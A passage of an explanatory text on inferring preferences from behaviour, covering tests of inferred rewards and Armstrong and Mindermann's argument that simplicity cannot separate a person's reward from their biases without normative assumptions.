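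A restricted reward is easier to refute. No reward based on the room alone can match both of the noisy expert's probabilities, so with enough data the observer learns that some assumption is wrong, though not which one. The history before each choice can also reveal a problem. If the expert follows one policy based on the recorded state, earlier events shouldn't help predict the next action. They would help with the expert who changes goals at midday, because an expert who has spent the last ten steps in A is probably in the morning phase and likely to stay.

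Predicting behaviour after a change in the environment is a harder test. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin, who estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. A false account of people's motives could pass one such test by luck, but it is much more likely to fit the original data.

### Simplicity and irrational agents

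Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well doesn't separate what people want from how they go wrong. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. An observer knows the policy perfectly and has to work out the reward and the planner from it.

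Without restrictions on the planner, every reward is possible, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since the planner may be irrational in each of them. Several of the possible explanations are also very simple:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Follows the observed policy whatever the reward |
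| 1 for the action the person takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for the action the person takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The person's true reward with its sign reversed | The person's true planner, applied to the reward with its sign reversed again |

The last row describes someone who wants the opposite of what they seem to want and is consistently wrong about how to get it.

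Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any correct pair of reward and planner yields the policy in one short step, and a few more short steps turn the policy into any of the first three rows, so those rows are at most slightly more complex than the simplest correct explanation. Reversing two signs also adds very little complexity, so the true explanation and its opposite are about equally complex.

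They then argue that any explanation people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the first three rows. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even one person's judgements vary from one occasion to the next. They therefore conjecture that an account of someone's biases contains information that the policy alone does not. As support, they cite the long failure to find a simple procedure for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour.

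The conjecture may be wrong, because the shortest description of human behaviour may itself refer to goals and imperfect planning. The reasonable explanation could then be as simple as the others or slightly simpler. Even a small difference in length can matter a lot, because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. But program length depends on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, and a different language could reverse that difference. The argument that simplicity can't reliably distinguish a reward from its opposite is therefore stronger than the claim that simplicity favours the degenerate explanations.

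Another reply is that many biases may be sensible ways to use limited time and brainpower, which would narrow down the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this approach is extremely difficult to carry out and wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. People often agree about what others want, and about when others are being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The Boltzmann rule is one such assumption. It requires experts to choose better actions more often than worse ones, which rules out the sign-reversed explanation. This requirement is reasonable for a competent driver but not for the chess player who keeps losing the queen.
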